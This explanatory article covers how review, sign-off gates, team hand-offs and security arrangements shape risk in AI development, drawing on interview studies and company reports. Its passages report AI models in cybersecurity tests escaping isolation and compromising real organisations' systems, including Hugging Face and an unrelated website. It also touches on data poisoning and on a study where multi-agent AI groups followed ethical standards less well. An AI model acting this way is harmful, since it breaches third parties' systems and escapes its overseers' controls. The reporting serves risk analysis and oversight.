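# How internal review and cross-team sign-off affect risk in AI development

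## Who builds an AI system, and what counts as a review

In internal review, an AI developer's own staff examine its data, code, models or products before the work goes further. In cross-team sign-off, several groups inside the company, commonly engineering, security, safety and legal, must each approve a release. Software companies used both practices long before language models existed. AI development relies more heavily on internal reviewers because outsiders see so little of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes public knowledge of how developers build, test and safeguard the most advanced models as limited, particularly for models that companies use only internally.

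### From data to users

The developer of a general-purpose language model, the kind of program that answers questions in a chatbot and writes code, first collects data. Researchers decide what text, code and images to gather, data engineers build the software that gathers and stores them, and data workers label and clean the examples. The team filters out duplicates, harmful material and documents that contain dangerous knowledge. Lawyers already have an interest at this stage because copyright and privacy law affect what the company may copy. Mistakes in this work are easy to overlook. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) points out that anyone who collects data chooses how to sample, label and link it, or accepts choices that somebody else made earlier.

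The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Researchers choose the model's design and the mix of data, and engineers keep tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. It is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so security staff guard them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law on advanced models, lists protections including encryption, detailed logs and a requirement that more than one person approve access.

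Post-training then adapts the base model to its intended uses. Staff train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Safety staff, who study how a model could cause harm and how to prevent it, typically help write those specifications and run some of the tests.

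Testing tends to run alongside the other stages of development. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source language models, describes evaluation throughout development, partly to catch abilities that had got worse. The developers used the findings to change later data and training. Who runs a test also matters. Google separates development evaluations, which track a model's progress towards its launch criteria during training, from assurance evaluations, which a group outside the model team runs at the end of key milestones for governance and review. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that specialist teams outside the model team also did manual red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) on the 2025 model, and that the model team received their high-level findings.

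Engineers build an AI system by joining a model to other software, such as a chat window, content filters and web search. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models. At this stage the work often passes from one profession to another. Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*. They note that data scientists learn statistics and how to fit models, typically to a dataset they are given, whereas software engineers learn to balance competing demands and to build and run whole systems. Companies divide the work in very different ways. In one organisation, a single team of eight, including one data scientist, built both the model and the product. In another, a small in-house team owned the product and supplied the data, while four data scientists at a different company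 built and ran the model. A hand-off is any point at which one team passes data, a model, code or a test result to another.

A developer's own staff or systems often use a new model before the public sees it. This is called internal deployment, and some models never go beyond it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. During research, the company confines models to sealed-off computing environments. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) and monitors it closely. After release, the company also adds protection against misuse at scale. Models can also cause harm before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during the company's internal cybersecurity tests, models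 running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In a public release, or external deployment, the developer offers the system to users through an app or website, lets other companies' software send requests to the model, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Legal and policy staff check the plan against the law and the company's own rules, and senior managers usually make the final decision. After the release, engineers keep changing the live system as complaints and usage data come in. Software companies judge such changes partly by their change failure rate, which is the share of changes to a live system that cause a fault needing a fix or a rollback (a return to the previous version).

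Job titles vary a good deal along this path. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a review of tools for governing AI, sorts the people inside an organisation into leaders, designers, developers and deployers. Large developers divide the work more finely. At OpenAI, the people who may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* include the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness (the company's term for its work on the most severe risks), the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel.

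### Defects, vulnerabilities and risk

Companies often start development from a model that another company has released. Suppose a retailer builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model and connects it to its order database. The chatbot should look up only the logged-in customer's orders, but an engineer has left out that check. It therefore returns any order whose number it receives, so a customer who mistypes a number can see a stranger's address. The missing check is a defect, meaning a flaw in data, code, model or configuration that makes a system behave differently from what its makers intended or from what is acceptable.

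The missing check is also a vulnerability, a defect that an attacker can exploit, because somebody can type in one number after another and copy the customer list. Many defects are not vulnerabilities. If the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, for example, some customers make a wasted trip, but an attacker gains nothing. The attacker can also be an AI model acting outside its instructions, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

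NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions of *vulnerability* in its glossary, some broader than others. One covers any software error that causes unintended behaviour, which would make the word a synonym for "defect". The most common definition is a weakness in a system, its security procedures, internal controls or implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Under that definition, a careless review procedure can count as a vulnerability.

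Vulnerabilities can arise at any stage from design to deployment, according to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. The retailer's leak could have begun with a designer who gave the chatbot access to the whole database, the engineer who forgot the check, or an administrator who switched it off on launch day. Reviewers who look only at the finished product face all three kinds of mistake at once, when the design mistake is already hard to undo. This problem has led to interest in early checks, which staff make during design, data preparation, coding or training rather than just before release. Software engineers call this "shifting left", after diagrams in which time runs from left to right.

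Risk is a different kind of thing from a flaw. Most of the definitions in NIST's *risk* entry treat it as a function of two quantities, the harm that an event would do and the likelihood that it will happen. The simplest such function multiplies them:

risk = likelihood × harm

If the retailer puts the chance of a leak within the year at 10 per cent and the cost at $1 million, the expected loss is $100,000. If restoring the check and limiting how many orders anyone can look up in an hour cuts the chance to 1 per cent and the likely cost to $200,000, the expected loss falls to $2,000. This is the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards are in place. The same missing check would carry almost no risk in a tool that three employees use to look up test orders.

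Multiplying likelihood by severity helps little with the gravest dangers. OpenAI considers a harm severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and there is no long record of such AI incidents from which to estimate their likelihood. The company therefore sorts models into tiers by what they can do, and uses "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a new tier. Much of reviewers' work on advanced models is this kind of judgement.

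### Sign-offs, gates and review boards

A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person or team, without which work may not go ahead. A gate is a point in development that work may pass only if it meets stated conditions. Those conditions can include sign-offs, but a gate can also be an automated check of a test score against a pass mark. OpenAI describes a gate before release, under which it does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a gate during training, which would make structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. The company's stated aspiration is for these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical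 industries use.

Some organisations also have a review board, a standing group drawn from several functions that examines proposed systems or releases and advises or decides on them. Its review is advisory if a manager may reject its recommendation, and binding if it can stop the work. Review under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as published in April 2025, is advisory. A group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs, management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the decision. These details may change, because Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework.

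### Checking, approving and auditing

People use the word "review" for three activities that require different skills and produce different records. Checking means looking for flaws, as red teams do and as engineers do when they read a colleague's code. It produces a list of findings, which may be empty. Approving means taking responsibility for letting the work go ahead, given what the checks have found and what they may have missed. It produces a decision recorded under someone's name. Auditing means finding out whether the checks took place and whether they were done well.

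At the retailer, a security engineer checks the system by trying other people's order numbers. The head of customer service reads the engineer's report and approves the launch. An auditor would ask to see the report, and might ask why nobody had tested what happens when a customer logs out halfway through a conversation.

Approving a release, testing a system and auditing the tests are different activities, and doing one does not accomplish the others. If five managers approve a release based on the same engineer's test, the system has been checked only once. A red team can find a serious flaw but have no say over the launch. An auditor can confirm that every scheduled test took place without learning much about whether those tests could have found the flaws that mattered.

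Audits may be internal or external. OpenAI's legal and compliance staff review whether the people who manage risk follow its framework, and outside auditors examine its security controls. In November 2026, OpenAI also began admitting four outside organisations as embedded assessors. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they assess the alignment of models and the company's safeguards and monitoring systems. Their examination of the company's monitoring comes closer to auditing than their tests of model alignment, which are a form of checking.

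### Two kinds of error

An approver can let a seriously flawed release through (a false approval) or hold back a sound one (a false rejection). With the same evidence, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. To see why, suppose that 10 of 100 proposed releases have a serious flaw, and that a set of tests gives each release a safety score. Sound releases mostly score higher than flawed ones, but the two groups' scores overlap.

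| Pass mark | Flawed releases let through (of 10) | Sound releases held back (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 5 |
| 80 | 1 | 25 |

Raising the pass mark blocks three more flawed releases, but also twenty more sound ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the company needs evidence that better separates flawed releases from sound ones. The test results can also be wrong. When Google staff manually reviewed content that automated safety tests had flagged, they found that the model's losses on those tests were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. An approver who relied on the raw scores would have judged the model too harshly.

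Where to put the pass mark depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This policy reduces false approvals but leads to some unnecessary safeguards and perhaps some unnecessary delay. Rejecting a release is not always the safer choice. If the retailer's next release contains the repair for the leaking chatbot, strangers can keep reading customers' addresses for as long as reviewers hold it back.

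False approvals are also easier to discover than false rejections. An accident or an attack may reveal a false approval, though it can stay hidden for years. A false rejection is hardly ever discovered, because the system is never released and so can't be shown to be safe in use. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's safety standard (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). There will be no public record of the model's use, which might have shown whether the decision prevented serious harm or the model would have done none.

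The same difficulty affects comparisons between ways of organising review. A company that adds a security team to its approvals may record more defects afterwards because more people are looking for them. A company with no serious incidents may have good reviewers or weak models, or may have been lucky. Ordinary software teams make enough changes for a meaningful change failure rate, but an AI developer releases only a few major models a year, and the worst outcomes are rare. Does adding reviewers, or moving them to a different point in the work, reduce harm, and what would anyone have to measure to find out?

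## Hand-offs between data science and engineering

When one team hands a dataset or a model to another, the files usually arrive intact, but often without an explanation of what a column means, which customers the data leaves out, or how the model treats inputs that were not in its training data. The receiving team fills the gaps with guesses. Because each team tests its own work against its own understanding, a wrong guess about the other team's work can pass every test. This is the main reason to expect defects at hand-offs. Practitioners often report such defects, but it is much harder to establish that the boundary between the teams causes them.

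### One feature, computed twice

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example wants to catch thieves who break into customers' accounts and order expensive goods. A data scientist trains a model on past orders. Its most important feature (an input value calculated from raw data) is the price of the new order divided by the customer's average order price. The model learns that a ratio above five is suspicious, and the system sends such orders to an employee to check.

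The data scientist calculates the average order value from the orders that the customer placed before the new one. The note to the engineering team gives only the formula, "order value divided by average order value". The original code is too slow for a live shop, so an engineer rewrites it to query the order database directly. The database already contains the new order when this version runs, so the average includes it.

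If a customer has *n* earlier orders averaging *m* dollars and now places one for *x* dollars, the two versions are:

data scientist's ratio = x / m

engineer's ratio = (n + 1)x / (nm + x)

For a typical order, where *x* equals *m*, both ratios are 1. As *x* grows, the data scientist's ratio grows without limit, while the engineer's ratio approaches but never reaches *n* + 1.

| Earlier orders (average $50) | New order | Data scientist's ratio | Engineer's ratio | Does the live system flag it? |
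|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $50 | 1 | 1 | No, correctly |
| 4 | $1,000 | 20 | 4.2 | No, wrongly |
| 4 | $10,000 | 200 | 4.9 | No, wrongly |
| 20 | $1,000 | 20 | 10.5 | Yes, correctly |

The live system can never flag an order from a customer with four or fewer earlier orders, however much the thief spends, yet every test passes. The data scientist tested the model on past orders held out of training, using the original calculation, and it caught most of the thefts. The engineer tested the new code on ordinary purchases, for which the two calculations agree. A joint test confirmed that the shop sends the model a number and quickly gets an answer. After launch, the system keeps raising alarms because it still catches thefts from long-standing customers. An approver would read accurate reports about parts that work, and a thief who noticed the gap could exploit it.

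To catch the defect, someone has to run the same past orders through both versions of the code and compare the numbers. The test is simple, but neither team has an obvious reason to see it as its job.

Engineers call the general problem training-serving skew, in which the data a model receives in use differs from the data it learned from. It can also arise without any rewriting, for instance when customers change their habits. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 50 interview and survey studies covering more than 4,700 practitioners. Seven of the studies reported training-serving skew, and eight reported that teams struggle with whole-system testing or neglect it. These counts are weak evidence of how common the problems are, since many of the studies focused on other topics.

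### What people in 28 organisations described

Nahar, Lewis, Shurui Zhou and Christian Kästner give the fullest account of the hand-off, based on interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations. Fourteen of the organisations built a model first and a product around it later, 12 started with the product and added a model, and two developed both in parallel. In 18 organisations, the team that built the model also deployed it, usually as a service that the product team's software could call. In four, the model team handed over code or model files for the product team to deploy. In five, a single team did everything, and one organisation had a separate deployment team.

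Teams that started with the model tended to neglect the product. One participant's customers liked the results but not the way the system looked and worked. Teams that started with the product tended to make impossible promises. For example, one project manager wanted to advertise a system with no false positives. The two organisations that worked on both in parallel reported fewer problems of this kind because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early, but two are too few to support a general rule.

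Model teams typically received little more than an accuracy target and some rules on data security. Only two participants from model teams had ever received a fairness requirement, and nobody mentioned one for explainability. Most model teams did not feel responsible for testing qualities that no one had asked for. A reviewer who joins at the end of such a project may find no test results for those qualities.

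Data caused the most frequent disputes. In most organisations, the model builders had not collected the data and did not fully understand it. One team received a spreadsheet with 50 rows. Another used a shared database whose records could have thousands of features, which colleagues had added without keeping track of them. Other teams changed data sources without warning. Model teams that hired their own data collectors were noticeably more satisfied, although one participant found that labelling companies disagreed widely when given the same vague specification. Another participant wanted a week or two with someone who knew the data, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it".

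Documentation rarely supplied the missing information. People kept important details in their heads, and one organisation lost a model when staff left. Shared terms also caused misunderstandings. For example, data scientists used "performance" to mean accuracy, while many engineers took it to mean response time.

Responsibility for testing was the least settled matter. Model teams commonly considered their work finished once they had measured accuracy. In several organisations the product team had no plan for testing the complete system either, and some companies gave the job to an existing quality-assurance department with no machine-learning experience. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected telemetry, the automatic records of how a live system behaves, so the other 17 would have had little chance of noticing the retailer's mistake after launch.

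The researchers collected reports of friction and did not count defects. They spoke to few managers and no dedicated data specialists, and in several organisations they heard from only one person. They also recruited mostly outside the largest technology companies, where participants described more settled processes.

### Wrong guesses and their origins

Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, define a mismatch as a problem that results from an incorrect assumption about part of the system and that people could have avoided by sharing information. In 20 interviews with data scientists, engineers and operations staff (who run live systems), they identified 140 mismatches and 232 missing pieces of information behind them. Of these, 36 per cent concerned the trained model, 24 per cent various kinds of data, 16 per cent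 the environment in which the model would run, 15 per cent the model's purpose, and the rest the engineers' development environment.

Specifications and test cases were the information about the model most often missing. When data scientists did supply test data, it often lacked faulty or unusual inputs, which is why the retailer's engineer tested only ordinary purchases. Several interviewees had problems similar to the retailer's. One described prototypes that relied on a complicated chain of data processing, which somebody then had to rebuild for the live system, with "so many opportunities there for mismatches". Another moved a model from one programming language to another and traced strange failures to differences in how the two languages handle decimal numbers.

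A follow-up survey of 31 people suggests why such gaps persist. All 16 data scientists considered it important to share the model's evaluation results. Engineers gave their highest ratings to test cases, known limitations and guidance on interpreting the model's output. The few respondents from operations and management cared more than the others about the computer configuration the model needs. Any profession that wrote the hand-off document alone would probably leave out something the next one needed.

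The study cannot show that defects are more common between teams than within them, because Lewis and colleagues deliberately excluded problems internal to one profession's work. They also excluded problems that shared information would not have solved.

*Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (Mailach and Siegmund, 2023) analysed 73 recorded talks and conversations (66 hours) from an online community of practitioners, most of whom held leading positions. It identified 17 recurring failures and traced them to separated teams, poor communication and a lack of informed leadership. In some companies, engineers had to rewrite every new version of a model entirely. In others, two teams built the same feature in slightly different ways, or gave similar names to features with different definitions. One speaker described someone who built a product and later learned by chance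 that the training data was only one of several streams, which explained why the model went wrong as soon as it was live.

Mailach and Siegmund conclude that better tools relieve the symptoms, but that the causes are usually organisational. Their method favours that conclusion, because they selected the first batch of talks by searching the transcripts for the word "team". They also leave open whether these failures are specific to machine learning or common to all software.

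### Teams that build on language models

Many product teams no longer train their own models, and instead write instructions, called prompts, for a language model that another company or department has trained. This removes some of the old hand-offs and creates others. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who were building such products and surveyed others, 182 of whom answered questions about language models. Teams argued over what counted as a bug because they often had no specification for a good answer. About 43 per cent of respondents reported trouble with the infrastructure for evaluating models. One engineer depended on a system that another team owned and nobody nearby understood, and had to find someone to ask when two weeks of results went missing from it. About 40 per cent had difficulty moving to a new model, because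 even a small change meant testing everything again. Fewer than 3 per cent of the people invited to the survey responded, and all of them worked for one company, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

With language models, the missing knowledge is often about what a good answer looks like. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) follows the daily work of one team whose developers needed teaching experts' judgement. The developers and experts wrote the evaluation criteria together. Because expert examples were scarce, the developers added artificial data and combined the experts' ratings with their own judgement and scores from a language model. An approver who sees only the final score can't tell how much of it reflects an expert's opinion. Evaluation also involves a wide range of professions. Only three of the 19 practitioners interviewed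 for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), which concerns the evaluation of products built on existing models, were data scientists, and the others included designers and marketing staff.

When several teams write one prompt, their instructions can conflict. *Arbiter* (2026) examines system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. In the long system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the instructions for keeping a to-do list contradicted those for saving finished code. The paper compares this to separate teams adding to a shared document without testing the result together. The comparison is plausible, but it is based on the prompt's text, not on observation of the people who wrote it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a better-documented case of changes that were tested separately and caused problems when combined.

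### Conway's law and Windows Vista

*Arbiter* draws on what is now called Conway's law. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), Conway argued that organisations which design systems "are constrained to produce designs which are copies of the communication structures" of those organisations. He reasoned that if two parts of a system work together, they need an interface, an agreed way of connecting, which their designers must negotiate. Two groups that cannot talk to each other therefore cannot produce a design that depends on an agreement between them. In one of Conway's examples, a research organisation assigned five people to write one compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) and three to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

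Conway admitted in a footnote that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as a negotiation. The claim also concerns the structure of systems, not how often they fail. At the retailer, it would predict two separate calculations of the average, but not that one of them was wrong.

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), made the connection to failures. They studied 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up a program, from Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system. Together these contained more than 50 million lines of code. For each binary they calculated eight organisational measures:

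- the number of engineers who had edited it and still worked at Microsoft
- the number who had edited it and since left
- the total number of edits
- how far down the hierarchy they could find a manager whose staff had made more than 75 per cent of the edits
- the share of the wider organisation that reported to that manager
- the share of edits that came from the organisation that owned the binary
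- the share of the binary's engineers who reported to the owning manager
- the number of organisations that had each made more than 10 per cent of the edits

They then used logistic regression, which turns such measures into a probability, to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release. They fitted the formula to a random two-thirds of the binaries, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. On average, 87 per cent of the binaries that the formula marked as failure-prone were (its precision), and it found 84 per cent of all the failure-prone binaries (its recall). They also compared it with formulas built from more traditional measures, this time across the whole system.

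| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational measures | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests had run | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

An approver is likely to see the kind of information in the last two rows. A formula based on test coverage alone missed almost half of the failure-prone binaries, while one that used only the organisation's records and its editing history missed about a sixth.

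### Do the boundaries cause the defects?

The Vista measures may predict failures without causing them. Components that are hard to build attract more engineers from more departments and need more edits, and they might fail just as often if one small team wrote them. Two of the eight measures, the numbers of engineers and edits, would directly reflect this difficulty. Engineers also edit code to fix bugs, so bugs can raise the edit count as well as result from edits. The comparison with code measures doesn't fully separate the two sets of measures, because the formula based on code changes also included the number of edits.

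Nagappan and colleagues checked whether they could drop any of the eight measures and found that each helped to explain the failures. The boundary measures therefore contain some information that the edit count lacks. But the published comparison uses separate formulas for organisational and code measures, so it does not show whether binaries edited by many departments failed more often than equally complex binaries edited by fewer.

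*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) examined whether developers whose tasks depended on each other also communicated with each other in 25 large open-source projects. How closely communication matched these dependencies had no statistical relationship with bugs or with the amount of code changed, whichever periods were compared. This is the best evidence against the view that missing conversations are a major cause of defects. The result may not carry over to AI companies, because open-source developers work largely in public and can usually read one another's code, while a data scientist who has no access to the live database is in a worse position.

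Experiments could settle more, but companies are unlikely to reorganise their departments at random. Researchers can run similar experiments with AI agents. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with groups whose members have different roles, in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The underlying model stays the same, so the differences come from how the work is organised. The groups achieved more but followed the ethical standards set by the model's developer less well. This supports the idea that dividing work can itself create risk. However, the study doesn't measure faulty hand-offs between human professions, and agents may fail to share information for different reasons from people. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a closer test of whether the way people delegate work to agents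 shapes software as human communication does, but reports no results.

A reviewer deciding where to look can use the Vista result even if the boundaries between departments don't cause defects, because a component that many departments have edited deserves extra testing either way. But a manager deciding whether to merge departments needs evidence that merging them would reduce defects, which none of these studies provides.

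### Integrated teams or written interfaces

Putting data scientists and engineers in the same team can prevent bad hand-offs by making fewer hand-offs necessary. Many of the speakers whom Mailach and Siegmund studied said this had helped. But Nahar and Lewis found data scientists working in isolation even inside small teams, including the only data scientist in a team of eight. Integration also becomes harder as the number of people grows. Conway pointed out that the number of possible conversations rises with roughly half the square of the headcount. Eight people form 28 pairs, and 80 people form 3,160. Training frontier models involves too many people for a company to put them all in one team.

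The alternative is to keep specialist teams and write down precisely what passes between them. For data, this can be a contract that defines each field and specifies how often the data will arrive and what quality to expect, with automatic checks that send an alert when the data changes. Some companies use a feature store, a central system that keeps one definition of each feature and supplies the feature for both training and live use. A feature store could have prevented the retailer's mistake if its definition specified which orders to count.

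Practitioners seem to prefer clearly defined responsibilities to learning about each other's fields. Busquim, Araújo and colleagues, in *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024), asked five data scientists and two engineers to rate six remedies for each of seven tasks. Participants fully agreed that clearly defined responsibilities were relevant in 47 of the 49 ratings, compared with only 15 for support for learning about each other's fields. For the task of connecting a model to the rest of the system, six of the seven fully agreed that documentation was relevant and the other partly agreed. The participants could see one another's votes, which may have encouraged agreement, and they were judging what seemed useful rather than what had reduced defects.

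Less reassuringly, all seven at least partly disagreed that engineers and data scientists need to collaborate on selecting data or evaluating the model. One engineer did not know how colleagues had evaluated the model in their current project. That division of labour is efficient, but the retailer's employees followed it too, and both the data scientist responsible for the model and the engineer responsible for the live code did their jobs.

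Clear responsibilities therefore help only if they cover how the parts fit together as well as the parts themselves. For a small product, an integrated team is probably the easier way to achieve this, because data scientists and engineers can ask each other about what they don't know. A large developer has little choice but to rely on specialist teams with written interfaces. It then needs a named person to test the assembled system on realistic and unusual cases, and a sign-off that depends on the results. The interface also has to work for security staff, a third group that may make its own assumptions.

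## Where security work sits

An AI developer can organize its security work in three ways, or combine them. A central team can review projects from outside, security engineers can work inside the teams that build models, or each team can have a security contact, an ordinary member trained to spot problems and call for help. Direct comparisons of the three at AI developers are lacking, so the case for each rests on reasoning, interviews and a few well-documented failures.

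### Three arrangements

Suppose the retailer has both the leaking chatbot and the fraud detector that misses thefts from customers with few past orders. A thief who knew about both faults could use the chatbot to find those customers and then break into their accounts.

A central security team would probably catch the chatbot's fault, because trying other people's order numbers is a routine test. Because it reviews every project, the team also has the best chance of noticing that the two faults are worse together. But a central reviewer knows little about the fraud detector beyond what its makers have written down. The formula "order value divided by average order value" looks like a matter for statisticians, and a reviewer who spends two days on the project is unlikely to ask which orders the average includes.

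A security engineer inside the fraud team would hear people discuss that average and could ask, while the code is still easy to change, what a thief might do with it. But the engineer would know little about the chatbot, which belongs to another team. Someone who shares a team's deadlines may also become less willing to object. And the company would need many people who understand both security and machine learning.

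A trained contact, whom software companies often call a security champion, costs the least and knows the product well. But the contact tends to recognise only the problems that the training covered, has another job to do, and may have no power to delay a release. For example, a data scientist whose course covered passwords and suspicious emails has no more reason than before to examine the average.

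In 2001 a computer worm exploited a one-line error in Microsoft's web server software. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes how this temporary pairing grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, a written set of security practices that 122 organisations had adopted in some form.

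### What AI adds

Companies usually assign security duties according to what each team builds or runs. AI adds several things to protect that cut across those lines.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, observe that security professionals think about who may read or change training data, while machine-learning professionals treat it as material for analysis. Either group can overlook poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that change what a model learns. If the model learns from public websites or its own users, an attacker can do this without breaking into any system. Access controls would not have stopped the Twitter users who taught a Microsoft chatbot to post abuse within 24 hours of its launch.

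Protecting a model is hard to assign to security staff alone. They can guard the files that contain its weights, but an attacker with only a customer's access can sometimes reconstruct how the model works by sending it many questions and studying the answers. Limiting the number of questions is a product decision, and the product team may not want to turn away its heaviest users.

Security teams may give low priority to the sealed-off environments in which staff test models, because these often hold nothing worth stealing. But a capable model inside one could attack other people's systems. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers, points out that most security systems protect an organisation from threats to itself. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that few existing tools protect third parties from a capable model that the organisation is running.

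Models that act through tools raise a similar problem. An engineer may connect a model to email, files and a database managed by three different teams, with nobody responsible for what the model can do with all three. Cloud computing companies publish which security duties are theirs and which are their customers'. Developers of AI agents often leave security to vague wording in the model's prompt, or to users who can't fully assess the risks, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026).

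### Who feels responsible

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. Everyone agreed that AI security mattered to the business, but only six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems against attacks aimed at the models.

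Both groups had reason to think someone else had dealt with the problem. Many security analysts assumed that the large companies behind popular machine-learning toolkits had already tested those toolkits against such attacks. Organisations that rented models from a cloud provider expected the provider to make them robust. Siva Kumar and colleagues also describe how the risk calculation is divided between two teams. Developers work out how much harm an attack would do, and an independent security team attacks the system to find out how likely an attack is to succeed. Neither team can estimate the risk unless they talk to each other.

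Three years later, Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023). Nearly half had never heard of attacks on models, and only one had put a defence in place. Almost nobody had tested a model against an attacker before release, and nobody monitored one for attacks afterwards. Companies had not made clear whose job this was, and machine-learning and security teams worked in isolation. Only one interviewee, who worked on military projects, had colleagues who specialised in both fields.

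These interviews also suggest that ordinary company training would do little for a trained contact. The courses participants described covered passwords, phishing and access to data, but not attacks on models. One engineer considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". The researchers recruited through a freelancing site, so their participants may have dealt less with security staff than employees of a large AI developer do.

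Some of this neglect may be less serious than it looks. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports on 15 interviews, and in eight of them practitioners mentioned a defence specific to machine learning. Often they had built it into their data processing and did not think of it as security. Asking such teams about "security" would make them seem more careless than they were. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that attacks on models were less common than ordinary security incidents. A company with a limited budget could therefore reasonably have dealt with ordinary threats such as phishing first.

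More recent evidence is thin. In a survey of 12 professionals, Kakkad and colleagues found a statistical association between a background in security and concern about attacks on models, but none for a background in machine learning. This contrast is fragile because the p-values (the probability of an association at least this strong if there were really none) were on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, so there were only two people to compare them with.

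Security specialists are unsure about responsibility too. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with staff who monitor their organisations for attacks and who use language models but don't build them. One asked who is responsible if a model makes a mistake. Another said people stop reviewing a model's work once it has gone well for a while.

### Anthropic's tests in another company's environment

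*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Irregular built all four test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet.

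The unchecked assumption that there was no internet connection was therefore written into the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and states that neither company knew about it. Irregular agrees that the access was unintentional, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. Neither company's account names a person or team responsible for confirming the setting before a run. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped to expose the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

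A second assumption made the first more dangerous. Irregular's engineers believed that no real organisation used the company name they had invented for one scenario, but their background check had missed a little-known website. Several models attacked that site. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, which involves at least thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Models are meant to attack things in these tests, so ordinary alarms go off all the time. A reviewer who read a sample of the records would probably have found nothing wrong. Irregular's mistake in this one scenario affected several of the developers it works for.

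The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026. Nobody noticed any of them until July, when OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 test runs. The search missed some runs with internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and so discovered the fourth incident.

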